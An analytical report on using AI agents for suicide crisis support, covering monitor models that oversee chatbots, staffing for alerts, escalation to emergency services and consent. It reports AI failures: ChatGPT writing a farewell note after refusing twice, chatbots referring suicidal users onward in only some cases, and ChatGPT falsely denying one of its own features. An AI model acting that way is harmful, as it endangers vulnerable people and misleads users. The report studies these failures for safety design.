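Suppose that people hint at suicide in 50 different ways, and that a service receives 1,000 such contacts a month, 20 of each kind. It has 50 counsellors, each of whom fails to recognise a different kind of hint. An AI agent that replaces them also fails to recognise just one kind. If contacts reach the counsellors at random, both arrangements miss an average of 20 a month. But the AI agent misses everyone who uses the hint it doesn't recognise, whereas the counsellors would miss about one in 50 of those people.

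| | Fifty counsellors | One AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts missed per month | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of missing this person once | 2% | 100% |
| Chance of missing them on two separate contacts | 0.04% | 100% |
| Contacts missed per month after one blind spot is corrected | 19.6 | 0 |

Calling again nearly always solves the problem when the counsellors are human, but it doesn't help with the AI agent until somebody finds the fault. The agent's one advantage is that a single correction removes all 20 failures.

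Real counsellors are less varied than this because they share training and assumptions, as the survey of Australian workers suggests. If ten of the 50 missed the same hint, a person who used it would have a 20% chance of going unnoticed on one contact and a 4% chance on both of two separate contacts, both far below 100%.

How much a service misses can also depend heavily on which model it chooses. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues trained several models on transcripts from Lebanon's national helpline for *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (September 2026). On the Arabic transcripts, the models found between 28% and 100% of positive cases. There were few test calls, and a model can score 100% by flagging everyone, so these figures can't be used to rank the models' quality. But if a helpline relied on the weakest model, every caller would be subject to that model's failings.

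### What people tell a machine

An AI agent asks every required question without tiring, and some people may also tell it more than they would tell a counsellor.

Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder who used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for support. Eleven valued being able to talk without being judged. One felt free to tell ChatGPT things they had withheld from a therapist. Others didn't want to burden friends or family, or found sexual anxiety too embarrassing to discuss with a doctor.

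These are people's own accounts, and everyone in the study had already chosen to use a chatbot. The researchers also excluded people with more severe conditions such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. A crisis line already removes some of the embarrassment, because callers can stay anonymous and never have to speak to the counsellor again, so it is unclear whether people would tell an AI agent more than they tell a counsellor on an anonymous line. Greater openness protects a person only if the agent recognises what they have disclosed and somebody can act on it.

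### The objection from empathy and consent

Neville argues that people in crisis want someone who can understand them emotionally, so it doesn't matter how well a chatbot simulates empathy. Neville cites an Australian survey published in 2022, in which users of the crisis service Lifeline and the general public overwhelmingly preferred a real person. About half said they would be less likely to use the service if they knew it was automated. Someone in acute distress may also be unable to read or understand the terms of service, which makes their consent doubtful.

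Simulated empathy can still comfort people. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants found ChatGPT friendlier than a therapist who had been "like a cold fish". The survey also predates the widespread use of chatbots, and it measured whether people preferred a person or a machine, when the alternative to a machine at a busy service may be no answer at all. A service can deal with much of the consent problem with one plain sentence that tells people they are talking to AI and offers a counsellor instead. But people only have that choice if a counsellor is available within a reasonable time.

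The reply is weakest for the people crisis lines most need to reach. Nine of Purohit and Heuer's 20 participants considered chatbots inadequate in an acute crisis, including six of the 11 who valued talking without being judged. One, who had turned to ChatGPT when facing a wait of about four months for professional help, said she would need immediate help from a human if she were actively suicidal. She also thought chatbots needed guidelines, because a suicidal person may lack the insight to accept that they are in danger. A service that waits for people to ask for a counsellor would fail those who don't accept that they are in danger.

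## Live monitoring by a supervisor

When a counsellor overlooks a sign of danger, a supervisor watching the conversation may still see it in time to intervene. An AI agent has no supervisor unless its operator provides one. Some mental health chatbots now have a partial substitute, a second model that monitors conversations and alerts staff. It can check every conversation, which no team of supervisors could do, but it raises false alarms. The monitors with published results mostly look for danger in what users write and do little to detect mistakes in the chatbot's replies.

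### What 988 requires

SAMHSA's quality plan requires centres that answer chats and texts to let supervisors watch conversations live and communicate with the counsellor. A supervisor can therefore suggest a question during the conversation. The plan doesn't specify how many conversations supervisors must watch live, so a centre can comply even if nobody watches any on a given night.

988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires each centre to have a supervisor available during all operating hours and to set out in writing how counsellors can reach one and when they must. Under the policy, counsellors should ideally get a supervisor's approval before requesting an emergency intervention, but they are not required to.

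In practice, access to supervisors varies. In an informal survey of crisis counsellors, *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024), some of the 47 respondents said they could get support during a difficult contact whenever they needed it, while others struggled to get it in time. One described a running chat in which staff and other volunteers answered questions within moments.

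### Asking for help and noticing a problem

A supervisor steps in either because the counsellor asks for help or because the supervisor notices something the counsellor has missed. An AI agent needs both routes, and its operator has to build them. To let the agent ask for help, the operator gives it a function that calls a member of staff and rules about when to use it. Like a centre's written policy on when counsellors must consult a supervisor, these rules might cover a suicide attempt in progress, a request for a human, or a person whose safety the agent can't establish. The operator can also tell the agent to call whenever it is unsure, but this won't help when the agent is confidently wrong.

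The monitor model replaces the supervisor who notices something unusual in a conversation. It should work even when the agent has detected nothing unusual, so it can't rely on the agent's assessment.

### From a score to a person in the conversation

A full replacement for live supervision would work like this:

1. After each turn, the monitor model reads the conversation so far and scores it, both for danger to the person and for mistakes by the agent.
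2. If either score passes a threshold, the system alerts a staff member and shows them the passage that caused the alert.
3. The agent keeps talking with the person and concentrates on their immediate safety.
4. The staff member reads the exchange and then dismisses the alert, keeps watching, joins the conversation or takes it over.
5. The system records the decision. If nobody responds within a set time, it alerts someone else.

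*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Ash, a mental health chatbot that already has parts of live monitoring. A separate classifier screens for suicide risk and self-harm. When it confirms a risk, the user sees a banner with crisis services, and the system checks Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

The wellness chatbot Sona has a well-developed version of the last step, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026). The first clinician to take an alert posts an "eyes" emoji in the team's channel so colleagues know somebody is dealing with it. The system then keeps reminding the clinician until they record what happened. All 365 alerts in the study had a complete record.

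Staff could also send the agent a private instruction, as a supervisor might message a counsellor. This would suit small problems, such as a question the agent failed to ask, and would spare the person a sudden change of voice.

### How much work the alerts create

In this hypothetical example, an AI agent holds 10,000 conversations a day, and 1% of them, or 100, are with people at high risk. The monitor model has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, measured over whole conversations, and staff spend ten minutes on each alert. For comparison, KFF's count for 988 works out to about 17,000 contacts a day.

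The monitor flags 95 of the 100 people at high risk and misses five. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 conversations, adding 495 false alarms. Staff therefore receive 590 alerts, of which about one in six is genuine. They need about 98 hours a day to read the alerts and decide what to do, not counting the conversations they then take over.

Moving the threshold changes both the number of people missed and the workload. The table assumes a plausible set of trade-offs for one monitor.

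| Sensitivity | Specificity | People missed per day | False alarms per day | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99% | 15 | 99 | 31 |
| 95% | 95% | 5 | 495 | 98 |
| 98% | 90% | 2 | 990 | 181 |
| 99% | 80% | 1 | 1,980 | 347 |

Each additional person takes more work to find. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 98% finds three more people a day but takes 83 more hours of work, or about 28 hours per person. Raising it from 98% to 99% finds one more person and takes another 165 hours.

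Even the most cautious setting takes far less staff time than having counsellors answer every conversation. If counsellors handled all 10,000 conversations one at a time, at 30 minutes each, they would need 5,000 hours a day. An operator that saves most of those hours can hardly argue that a low threshold is too expensive. But a low threshold also means that staff spend nearly all their time dismissing false alerts, which may make them less attentive to the genuine ones.

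The share of genuine alerts also depends on who uses the service. If 5% of conversations were with people at high risk, the original monitor would raise 475 true alerts and 475 false ones. A monitor that seems efficient on a crisis line may therefore produce almost entirely false alarms in a general wellness app, where fewer users are at high risk.

Operators also need to check whether a monitor's published specificity is per message or per conversation. Suppose a monitor correctly ignores 95% of harmless messages and scores 20 messages in a conversation. If its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of harmless conversations at least once. To flag only 5% of them, it would have to be wrong about no more than one harmless message in about 390. Messages in the same conversation resemble one another, so the real share of conversations flagged would be lower than 64%, but a per-message specificity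 can still make a monitor look far more usable than it is.

### Why 98 hours is not enough

Ninety-eight hours a day is just over four people working around the clock. With four on duty, alerts would arrive slightly faster than staff could clear them, and the queue would keep growing. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives an average wait of between six and seven minutes with five people on duty and less than two minutes with six, or 144 staff hours a day. These waits assume that alerts arrive at random at the same average rate all day, so a real service would need extra staff at busy times.

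A few minutes can matter a lot in a text conversation. In six minutes, the agent may send several more replies, and these could be poor if its own mistake caused the alert. The person may also leave, and staff can then reach them only by phone or in writing, if the service has their contact details.

### Approving replies, watching, or reading afterwards

Staff can oversee an AI agent more closely than this by approving each reply before the person sees it, watching conversations with the power to interrupt, or reading every transcript shortly afterwards. The next table compares the workload for the same 10,000 conversations, based on four assumptions: the agent sends 20 replies per conversation, approving a reply takes 30 seconds, one person can watch ten conversations at once, and reading a finished transcript takes five minutes.

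| What staff do | Staff hours per day | When they can deal with a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each reply | 1,667 | Before the person sees it |
| Watch every conversation | 500 | Soon after it appears, if they notice it |
| Respond to a monitor's alerts | 98 | After an alert, if there is one |
| Read every transcript afterwards | 833 | After the conversation has ended |

Having a supervisor approve every reply before it is sent gives the best protection against a harmful one, but it adds at least ten minutes of waiting to each conversation. Software that needs this approval is also not an AI agent in the sense used here, because a person remains responsible for each message. Watching conversations live is quicker, but nobody can closely follow ten distressed people at once. Reading transcripts afterwards leaves time for careful judgement and can lead to a follow-up call, but it happens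 too late to change the conversation.

Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 chatbots from studies conducted between 2023 and 2025 in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, and found that only a few had continuing human oversight. Trained counsellors supervised the replies of one, VCounselor, in real time. The makers of another, Clare R, deliberately set its filter to flag too much so that people could review the excess.

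### The Therabot trial

In the best-known example of close supervision, staff oversaw the conversations in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used the chatbot and 104 others served as a control group. If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

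Staff had to step in 28 times during a trial of the chatbot Therabot, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Fifteen of these interventions were for safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts. The other 13 corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

Users averaged 260 messages each, or about 27,600 altogether. Staff intervened about once per thousand messages, which is about one intervention for every four users. Users spent an average of six hours with Therabot, so someone reading along would have intervened about once every 23 hours of conversation.

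Reports differ on when staff read Therabot's messages. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) states that a human reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. But staff had to correct 13 inappropriate replies, which they could have blocked if they had been approving messages in advance. This suggests that staff read the messages after users had already seen them.

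Therabot's language models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, date from 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which would make safety concerns less common than on a crisis line. The mix of reasons for stepping in is still relevant, because the 13 bad replies accounted for nearly half of the times staff were needed. A monitor that looked only for danger in users' messages would have had no reason to flag most of those replies.

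Therabot's users improved considerably, but staff were ready to intervene during the trial, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot would have been safe without them. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that staff at a large service could review every interaction, and suggest using classifiers to select conversations for people to read.

### Monitor models in use

Sona provides the most detailed figures so far on that approach. In July 2026, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety began using it. After each conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 read the transcript and alerted clinicians if it contained signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. The model raised 50 alerts over 30 days. A questionnaire that asked about suicidal thoughts raised another 234.

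Clinicians responded quickly but often couldn't reach the person. On average, they made their first attempt 11.5 minutes after the alert, and half of the attempts came within seven minutes. They reached only 73 of the 172 people who had triggered an alert. Of the 99 they never reached, 55 later talked to Sona again and together had 546 more conversations with it.

More than half of the people whom staff couldn't reach were still willing to open the app and type. This is a good argument for live monitoring, because a clinician who could join the chat would have had many more chances to talk to them. One person did not respond to several attempts to contact them after a first alert. A month later, after a second alert, they answered a text message and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a plan.

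Glasner and colleagues also tested the monitor on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 that contained no sign of a crisis. If it performed as well on the 10,000 conversations in the example, it would miss nobody and send staff about 164 alerts a day, which would take 27 hours to handle. At the lower ends of the study's confidence intervals (93.8% sensitivity and 97.7% specificity), it would miss six people and send about 322 alerts, which would take 54 hours.

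Current models may therefore do better than the 95% assumed above. But the 309 comparison conversations included no ambiguous cases, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. The test also used complete conversations, while a monitor that scores each turn has less information.

Staffing was also a weakness, because Sona's clinicians worked around the clock but only five days a week. Eight of the 50 conversational alerts came at weekends, when nobody was on duty. The researchers could schedule questionnaires for staffed hours, but conversations with Sona could trigger an alert at any time. A 988 centre with the same gap would break the rule that a supervisor must be available whenever the centre is open.

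Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a classifier that monitored conversations as they happened. Its developers had made it highly sensitive. In a two-week pilot in late 2025, 125 people used the chatbot, which came from the company Spring Health. The classifier raised ten alerts, and a clinician read each transcript within two hours. None of the ten people needed a call. Five of the alerts were for possible self-harm, and involved things like a fear of dying during a panic attack or a feeling of being a burden.

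The large number of false alarms is unsurprising, because the pilot excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. For the same reason, the result can't show how many people in danger the classifier would miss. The two-hour limit was reasonable for that group, but two hours would be far too long on a crisis line, however quickly the software raised the alert.

Other studies reveal even less about accuracy. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could watch a chatbot's exchanges with students and receive alerts, but no alerts came. That could mean nothing went wrong or that the monitor wasn't sensitive enough. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, from the Charité hospital in Berlin, two researchers read transcripts twice a week. This could uncover faults in the software, but someone who disclosed a crisis just after one reading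 might wait three or four days for the next. The study did not measure how often the software missed a risk or raised a false alarm.

### When the agent and the monitor miss the same thing

An agent and a monitor that run on similar models may miss the same hints, in which case staff receive no alert. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind Ash, provide some evidence on how much such failures overlap. They had an AI judge search 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025 for mentions of suicide or self-harm, and it flagged 800. Ash's classifier had already detected 456 of those, so psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 contained such a mention. In 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, Ash itself had given the user details of crisis services.

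Even if all 456 of its detections were correct, the classifier found at most 85% of the cases that the judge identified. The agent caught nearly all the cases the classifier missed, which it couldn't have done if both missed the same ones. The two are designed differently. The classifier first compares messages by meaning, using numerical representations called embeddings, and a language model then checks the matches. It processes only the user's messages, not Ash's replies.

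If a monitor doesn't see the agent's replies, they can't lead it to underestimate the risk, but it can't detect bad advice in them either. A monitor that reads only part of the exchange may also lack context. For example, one user had worked out a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier detected nothing, but Ash recognised the meaning and gave details of crisis services.

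The overlap could be larger than these figures suggest, because psychologists read only the conversations that the AI judge had flagged. A hint that the agent, the classifier and the judge all missed would not appear in the results. The December figures, which show no failures by Ash, are also less reassuring than they seem, because psychologists read a conversation that month only if the judge had flagged it in at least three of four runs. In September, one run had been enough.

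Buying the monitor from a different company may not solve the problem. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study of veterans' cases in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini together rated the most acute cases lower than clinicians did and the least acute cases higher. Those models are now outdated, but the study shows that systems from competing companies can err in the same direction. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* calls for continuous, independent oversight of such tools, and operators will need to test for that independence.

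One way to do so is to run two monitors and alert staff when either raises a flag. In the example, two monitors with 95% sensitivity and specificity and unrelated errors would together miss about one person every four days, compared with five a day for one monitor. Staff would need about 177 hours a day to handle the alerts, slightly less than with one monitor at the 98% setting, which would still miss two people a day. If the two monitors made identical errors, the second would add no work and find no one the first had missed. An operator that adds a second monitor and sees hardly any new alerts should therefore suspect that both monitors miss the same people.

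## Escalation to a person or to emergency services

A monitor's alert helps only if somebody who can act on it reaches the person in danger. Crisis lines have a detailed procedure for this, which can end with sending police or an ambulance. AI agents mostly give people a phone number for a service, which they then have to call themselves. Sending emergency services is the most intrusive thing a crisis line does, and a company that automated it badly could hurt people and discourage others from speaking openly.

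### The procedure at 988

The 988 Lifeline last revised its Suicide Safety Policy in June 2024. The policy was due for review by 27 May 2026, but no newer version seems to have appeared.

The counsellor first judges whether the risk is imminent. According to the guide that 988 Lifeline publishes with the policy, the risk may be imminent when someone expresses a desire and an intent to die and is able to act on them. Many callers have suicidal thoughts without meeting that definition.

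The counsellor then looks for the least invasive step that could keep the person safe, such as a safety plan, a friend who comes over, a trip to hospital with a relative, or a visit from a mobile crisis team, which includes mental health workers. Centres must collect information on such local alternatives. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the callers in Gould's interviews had made a plan with their counsellor for managing suicidal thoughts. These callers were more likely than the others to say the call had stopped them from acting on those thoughts, though people who can make a plan may be in less danger to begin with.

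The counsellor can consult a supervisor before requesting emergency services, and may request them without the person's consent only as a last resort. Agreement under pressure doesn't count as consent. The policy requires the counsellor to request emergency services, with or without consent, if an attempt is already in progress, or if the person is at imminent risk and can't or won't do anything to stay safe.

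After requesting help, the centre has to confirm that it arrived. The counsellor can stay on the line until they hear the responders arrive, or check with the 911 centre, the hospital or the person. If the responders didn't find the person, the counsellor can try to contact the person again, ask a relative to check on them, or ask the police to keep checking.

Finally, a supervisor reviews every such request, ideally within 72 hours and together with the counsellor. The review form covers whether the risk was imminent, whether the counsellor sought consent, and whether they had exhausted the other options. However, supervisors do this review only when the centre asked for emergency services. If a counsellor should have asked for them but didn't, the mistake may come to light only through sampled review or after a death.

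### How unevenly counsellors sent help

Before the network had a policy on imminent risk, centres often failed to send help when they should have. Eight centres started a rescue in only 37.9% of cases where callers had already acted. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* also describes 33 monitored calls during which an attempt was in progress. Observers knew that emergency services were sent in six. In eight others the caller changed their mind, and in the remaining 19 the observers heard nothing that reduced the danger.

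The same paper reports better figures from 2012, after the policy came in. Over nine months, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after each call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk, 491 calls in all. An attempt was in progress in 99 of these calls, and emergency services went to 76 of those callers (76.8%). Part of the improvement may come from the change of method. Outside observers produced the earlier figure of six in 33, whereas in 2012 counsellors reported on their own calls and could not report a risk they had failed to notice.

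Across all 491 calls, counsellors gained some form of cooperation in 76.4% and sent emergency services without the caller's consent in 24.6%. In 39.1%, they judged that the danger had fallen enough during the call to make emergency services unnecessary. Volunteers acted without consent in 42.7% of their calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. Paid staff may have done so less often because they had more practice, since counsellors who worked longer hours also gained cooperation more often.

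Calls led to action without the caller's consent 18.2% of the time when the caller engaged well with the counsellor, and 53.7% of the time otherwise. The conversation can't explain the whole difference, because callers in the worst state are the hardest to engage. Still, a service whose AI agent is poor at gaining callers' cooperation can expect to act without consent more often.

Mad in America, a publication critical of psychiatry, obtained a SAMHSA survey covering 1,020,142 calls in the financial year 2017–18. Centres treated 21,055 of these, about one in 50, as needing a rescue, though some of the callers cooperated. In a study of four centres, the share of calls that led to a police visit ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some centres may get more dangerous calls than others, but a seventeenfold difference suggests they also had very different thresholds for involving the police.

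### The harm of sending police needlessly

Since 2024, the 988 network has required centres to teach counsellors what can go wrong when police are involved. In a 2024 statement about police involvement, 988 Lifeline lists dangers that include injury or death caused by armed police, discrimination against minorities and disabled people, and bills for ambulances and hospital stays. A police visit can also cause trauma and shame that deter someone from asking for help again. Some people may be in danger from someone they live with, such as an abusive partner who wants to know why the police are there.

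A veteran who worked in aircraft maintenance told Mad in America that he called a crisis line during his lunch break because he felt low, and cut the call short to get back to work. Twenty minutes later, police took his access badge and led him to an ambulance in front of his colleagues. The ambulance cost him $1,050, and he no longer trusts the line. A law student described two weeks in hospital and a bill for $50,000. Both accounts give only the caller's side and predate 988.

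Encounters with police are sometimes fatal. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites data from 2022 showing that 21% of deaths involving police also involved mental illness or a substance use disorder. It compares this with the 5% or less of the population who have a serious and persistent mental illness, but this exaggerates the contrast because the first figure covers many more conditions. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, people's accounts of the police ranged from beatings to kindness, while most accounts of ambulance crews were positive. The treatment a person receives in a crisis may therefore depend heavily on who responds.

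Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that the practices of every 988 centre compromise callers' safety, privacy and autonomy. The network dropped the term "active rescue" when it revised its policy in 2022, but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that little had changed in practice.

988 Lifeline argues in its defence that people who contact a suicide prevention service are usually ambivalent about dying, and that acute distress can prevent them from seeing alternatives. Bart Andrews, an executive at a Missouri centre, made the argument more bluntly to Mad in America, saying he would rather have someone angry about a police visit than dead. But he also conceded that there is no evidence that hospitalising people at risk is particularly helpful.

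The case for sending help is strong when an attempt is in progress, because the counsellor doesn't have to predict anything. It is much weaker when the counsellor has to predict what someone will do, because even experienced clinicians predict suicide poorly.

### What an AI agent cannot do by default

A 988 counsellor doesn't know where the person is either, but can find out by giving the emergency operator the time of the call or the IP address. The operator then gets a location from telecommunications records or the phone itself. This works because 988 centres have relationships with the emergency services. The policy requires each 988 centre to set up a formal arrangement with its nearest 911 centre, or to document that it tried.

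An AI agent has no such arrangement unless its operator makes one. The company may hold an email address, payment details or an IP address, but somebody would still have to find the right emergency service, possibly in another country, and persuade it that the report was genuine.

The agent also has no authority to decide. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that clinicians, unlike AI, accept a duty of care, with enforceable legal limits on when and how to act.

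An operator could connect a monitor model directly to the emergency services, but the number of false alarms would be intolerable. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations a day, the monitor would send police to someone who was not at high risk 495 times a day. Even a monitor as accurate as Sona's was in testing would do this about 64 times a day. Human counsellors sending help to one in 50 people would make about 200 requests a day. Nobody knows how many of those would be unnecessary, but the counsellors would at least have talked to the person and tried something gentler first.

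The remaining option is to refer the user to other help, and chatbots don't always do even that. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people who had been drawn into delusional conversations. It found that when users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them elsewhere in only 56.4% of cases.

People also often ignore the helpline number. One person quoted in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to AI in a crisis, was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". That person went to sleep without calling, as did 16% of the people in the study. The researchers take this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That is often plausible, but a chatbot can't tell whether a silent user is asleep.

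### What AI companies do

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, based partly on a workshop with company representatives in March 2026, describes a range of responses, from helpline referrals to calming techniques. It lists handing users over to human care among the unsolved problems, especially when users would rather keep talking to AI.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, involves people in escalation. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person themselves. Human reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI's target for this is under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with a link to advice but no transcript. Parents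 can receive similar alerts about a teenager's linked account.

Warning the user first is honest and lets them speak for themselves. It also gives them time to remove the contact, which they can do whenever they like. An hour is slow compared with Sona, whose clinicians usually tried to reach someone within minutes. The contact may be asleep or may not know what to do, and OpenAI's description of the feature includes no check on whether the contact reached the user. The feature is a weak substitute for a crisis line's procedure, but it can reach people who would never call one.

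The feature can do so only if users know about it. When Chatterjee tested it for NPR in September 2026, neither she nor her editor, both existing users, had received a notice about it. A colleague who set up a new account didn't get one either. When she asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT replied that it saw no such feature and suggested she was thinking of another app. It corrected itself when challenged. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported good adoption but gave no figures.

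This was an informal test with a handful of users, but it suggests that some people will first hear of the feature when they are already in crisis and least able to set it up. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told Chatterjee that the company should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for something similar, a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. But they already knew how much other people could help, and someone who has never confided in anyone may not respond to a chatbot's suggestion.

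### Sophie Rottenberg

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a person. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had moved in with her parents the previous autumn and was seeing a therapist. Her father was a psychologist who studied depression. Her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal.

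Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to set it up as a therapist called Harry, and had told it about her suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and call 988. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, ChatGPT never assessed how likely she was to attempt suicide. It twice refused to write a farewell note for her, but wrote one to her parents when she asked a third time.

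A crisis line supervisor would have regarded that request as an emergency. As far as NPR's account shows, no one at OpenAI saw it. If someone had, people nearby could have been with her within minutes, so a duty to escalate might have saved her life.

But Reiley's daughter might also have told ChatGPT less if she had known it could alert someone. She had kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, and Reiley believes she was deeply ashamed of falling apart. Reiley also thinks that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to other people. If so, a duty to alert someone could have helped her even if it stopped her from confiding in ChatGPT. It is impossible to know which would have happened. Trusted Contact did not exist at the time, and she would have had to name someone in advance.

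Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have asked Rottenberg why she was reluctant to tell her therapist, and that it had failed to help her find a way to tell the therapist or her parents. ChatGPT could have helped without breaking a confidence, for instance by offering to draft a message for her to send.

### Whether people would stop talking

Some evidence suggests that the people in most danger are the least keen on escalation. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The more serious their problems, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis. When they ranked their preferences, 21.8% put immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% put it last. Most were already receiving care, and their most common reason for turning to AI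 was that they did not want to burden others, so an alert to a friend or parent would defeat that purpose.

The respondents had all chosen to use AI, so the survey probably under-represents people who prefer human help. Their stated preferences also don't show what they would do in a crisis, or what they would be glad of afterwards.

Research on other services suggests that the fear can keep people from seeking help. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because a call could lead to involuntary psychiatric detention. In *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, a study of young survivors of sexual assault, 16 participants had sought no formal help partly because staff might have to report what had happened, and for nine of them this was the main reason. The stakes and rules are different there, but the worry about losing control is similar.

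A rough calculation shows how many people a duty to escalate could deter from disclosing danger before it reached fewer people than signposting does. Suppose 100 people tell an AI agent that they are in danger, and signposting alone gets 20 of them to a human service. If staff instead tried to reach everyone who disclosed danger and succeeded with 42%, as Sona's clinicians did, they would reach more than 20 people unless more than half of the 100 stopped disclosing. The figure of 20 is a guess, and the calculation treats everyone alike. If the people who stop disclosing are the ones in most danger, the duty could do harm long before half of the 100 have stopped. Those people would also lose the agent's support.

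Keeping the rules secret would deter people less, but they would lose trust in the service when they found out. The veteran in Mad in America's report did not know that the line could trace his call. Crisis lines disagree about what to tell callers. Stacy Ashton, who runs a centre in British Columbia, worries that standard warnings make callers feel that they can't mention suicide, while Andrews's centre usually tells callers what could happen and believes this does more good than harm. The argument for openness is stronger for an AI agent, because companies store the conversations and many users assume that nobody will read them. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues also ranked honesty above warmth.

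The best compromise is to escalate in ways people can usually accept, and to act against their wishes only in the narrow cases where a 988 counsellor would. Staff who receive an alert should see only what they need to judge the danger, and relatives should see less than staff do.

### A rebuilt path

Wilcox suggested to NPR that a trained person could join a chatbot conversation when someone is at risk. This warm transfer would remove the hardest part of signposting, which is having to start again with a stranger somewhere else. A service would need all the steps in the table to make the transfer reliable. The two-minute limit is a suggestion, and the follow-up timing comes from 988's standards.

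| Step | What should happen | How it can fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent, the monitor model or the person asks for a counsellor | The system misses a veiled disclosure or flags a harmless remark | Missed cases and false alarms, including in a sample of unflagged conversations |
| Consent | The agent explains its concern and offers a counsellor in the same chat | The person refuses, and the agent either nags or drops the subject | Share who accept; what the agent does after a refusal |
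| Warm transfer | The counsellor gets a summary and the transcript, and the agent stays until the counsellor has taken over | The summary leaves out or invents something important | Errors that counsellors find; people who leave during the handover |
| Maximum wait | A counsellor joins within two minutes if the risk may be imminent | Nobody is free | Share of waits over the limit, counting people who gave up |
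| Fallback | A partner crisis line takes over, or staff call or text a person who has left | The partner is busy, or there are no contact details | Share of people at high risk who never spoke to anyone |
| Confirmation | Staff check that a counsellor, relative or emergency service reached the person | The service counts a sent message as help received | Share of escalations with confirmed contact |
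| Follow-up | Staff get in touch after 24 to 72 hours, and a supervisor reviews the decision | Nobody calls, or the person feels punished and never returns | Share reached; whether they would disclose again |

Escalation has a chance of working if the service asks for a phone number, a rough location and a preferred contact before the conversation turns to suicide, and explains when staff would use them. People should be able to decline and still use the service, even though staff will then have no way to find some of them.

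If the person refuses outside help, the agent should keep talking. *AI and Suicide Prevention* warns that ending a conversation with someone in crisis can itself do harm. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) has a coding scheme that could be used to measure how well the agent continues. The scheme records whether the next reply asks about immediate danger, the person's feelings, or what makes it hard to reach out, and whether the reply mainly steers the person towards outside help or continues the conversation. A good agent would probably do some of each. If the danger still seems imminent, a supervisor should decide whether to request emergency services, and should try to speak to the person first.

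Meeting the maximum wait is expensive, because counsellors have to be free before anyone needs them. If the service makes 100 transfers a day, each lasting 30 minutes, the conversations take only 50 hours, which is enough work for just over two counsellors around the clock. But if transfers arrive at random, the Erlang C formula shows that about one person in six would wait longer than two minutes with four counsellors on duty, and about one in 60 with six. Keeping six on duty would mean paying for 144 hours a day. A smaller service could share counsellors with an existing crisis line, provided that its transfers didn't make the line's own callers wait longer.

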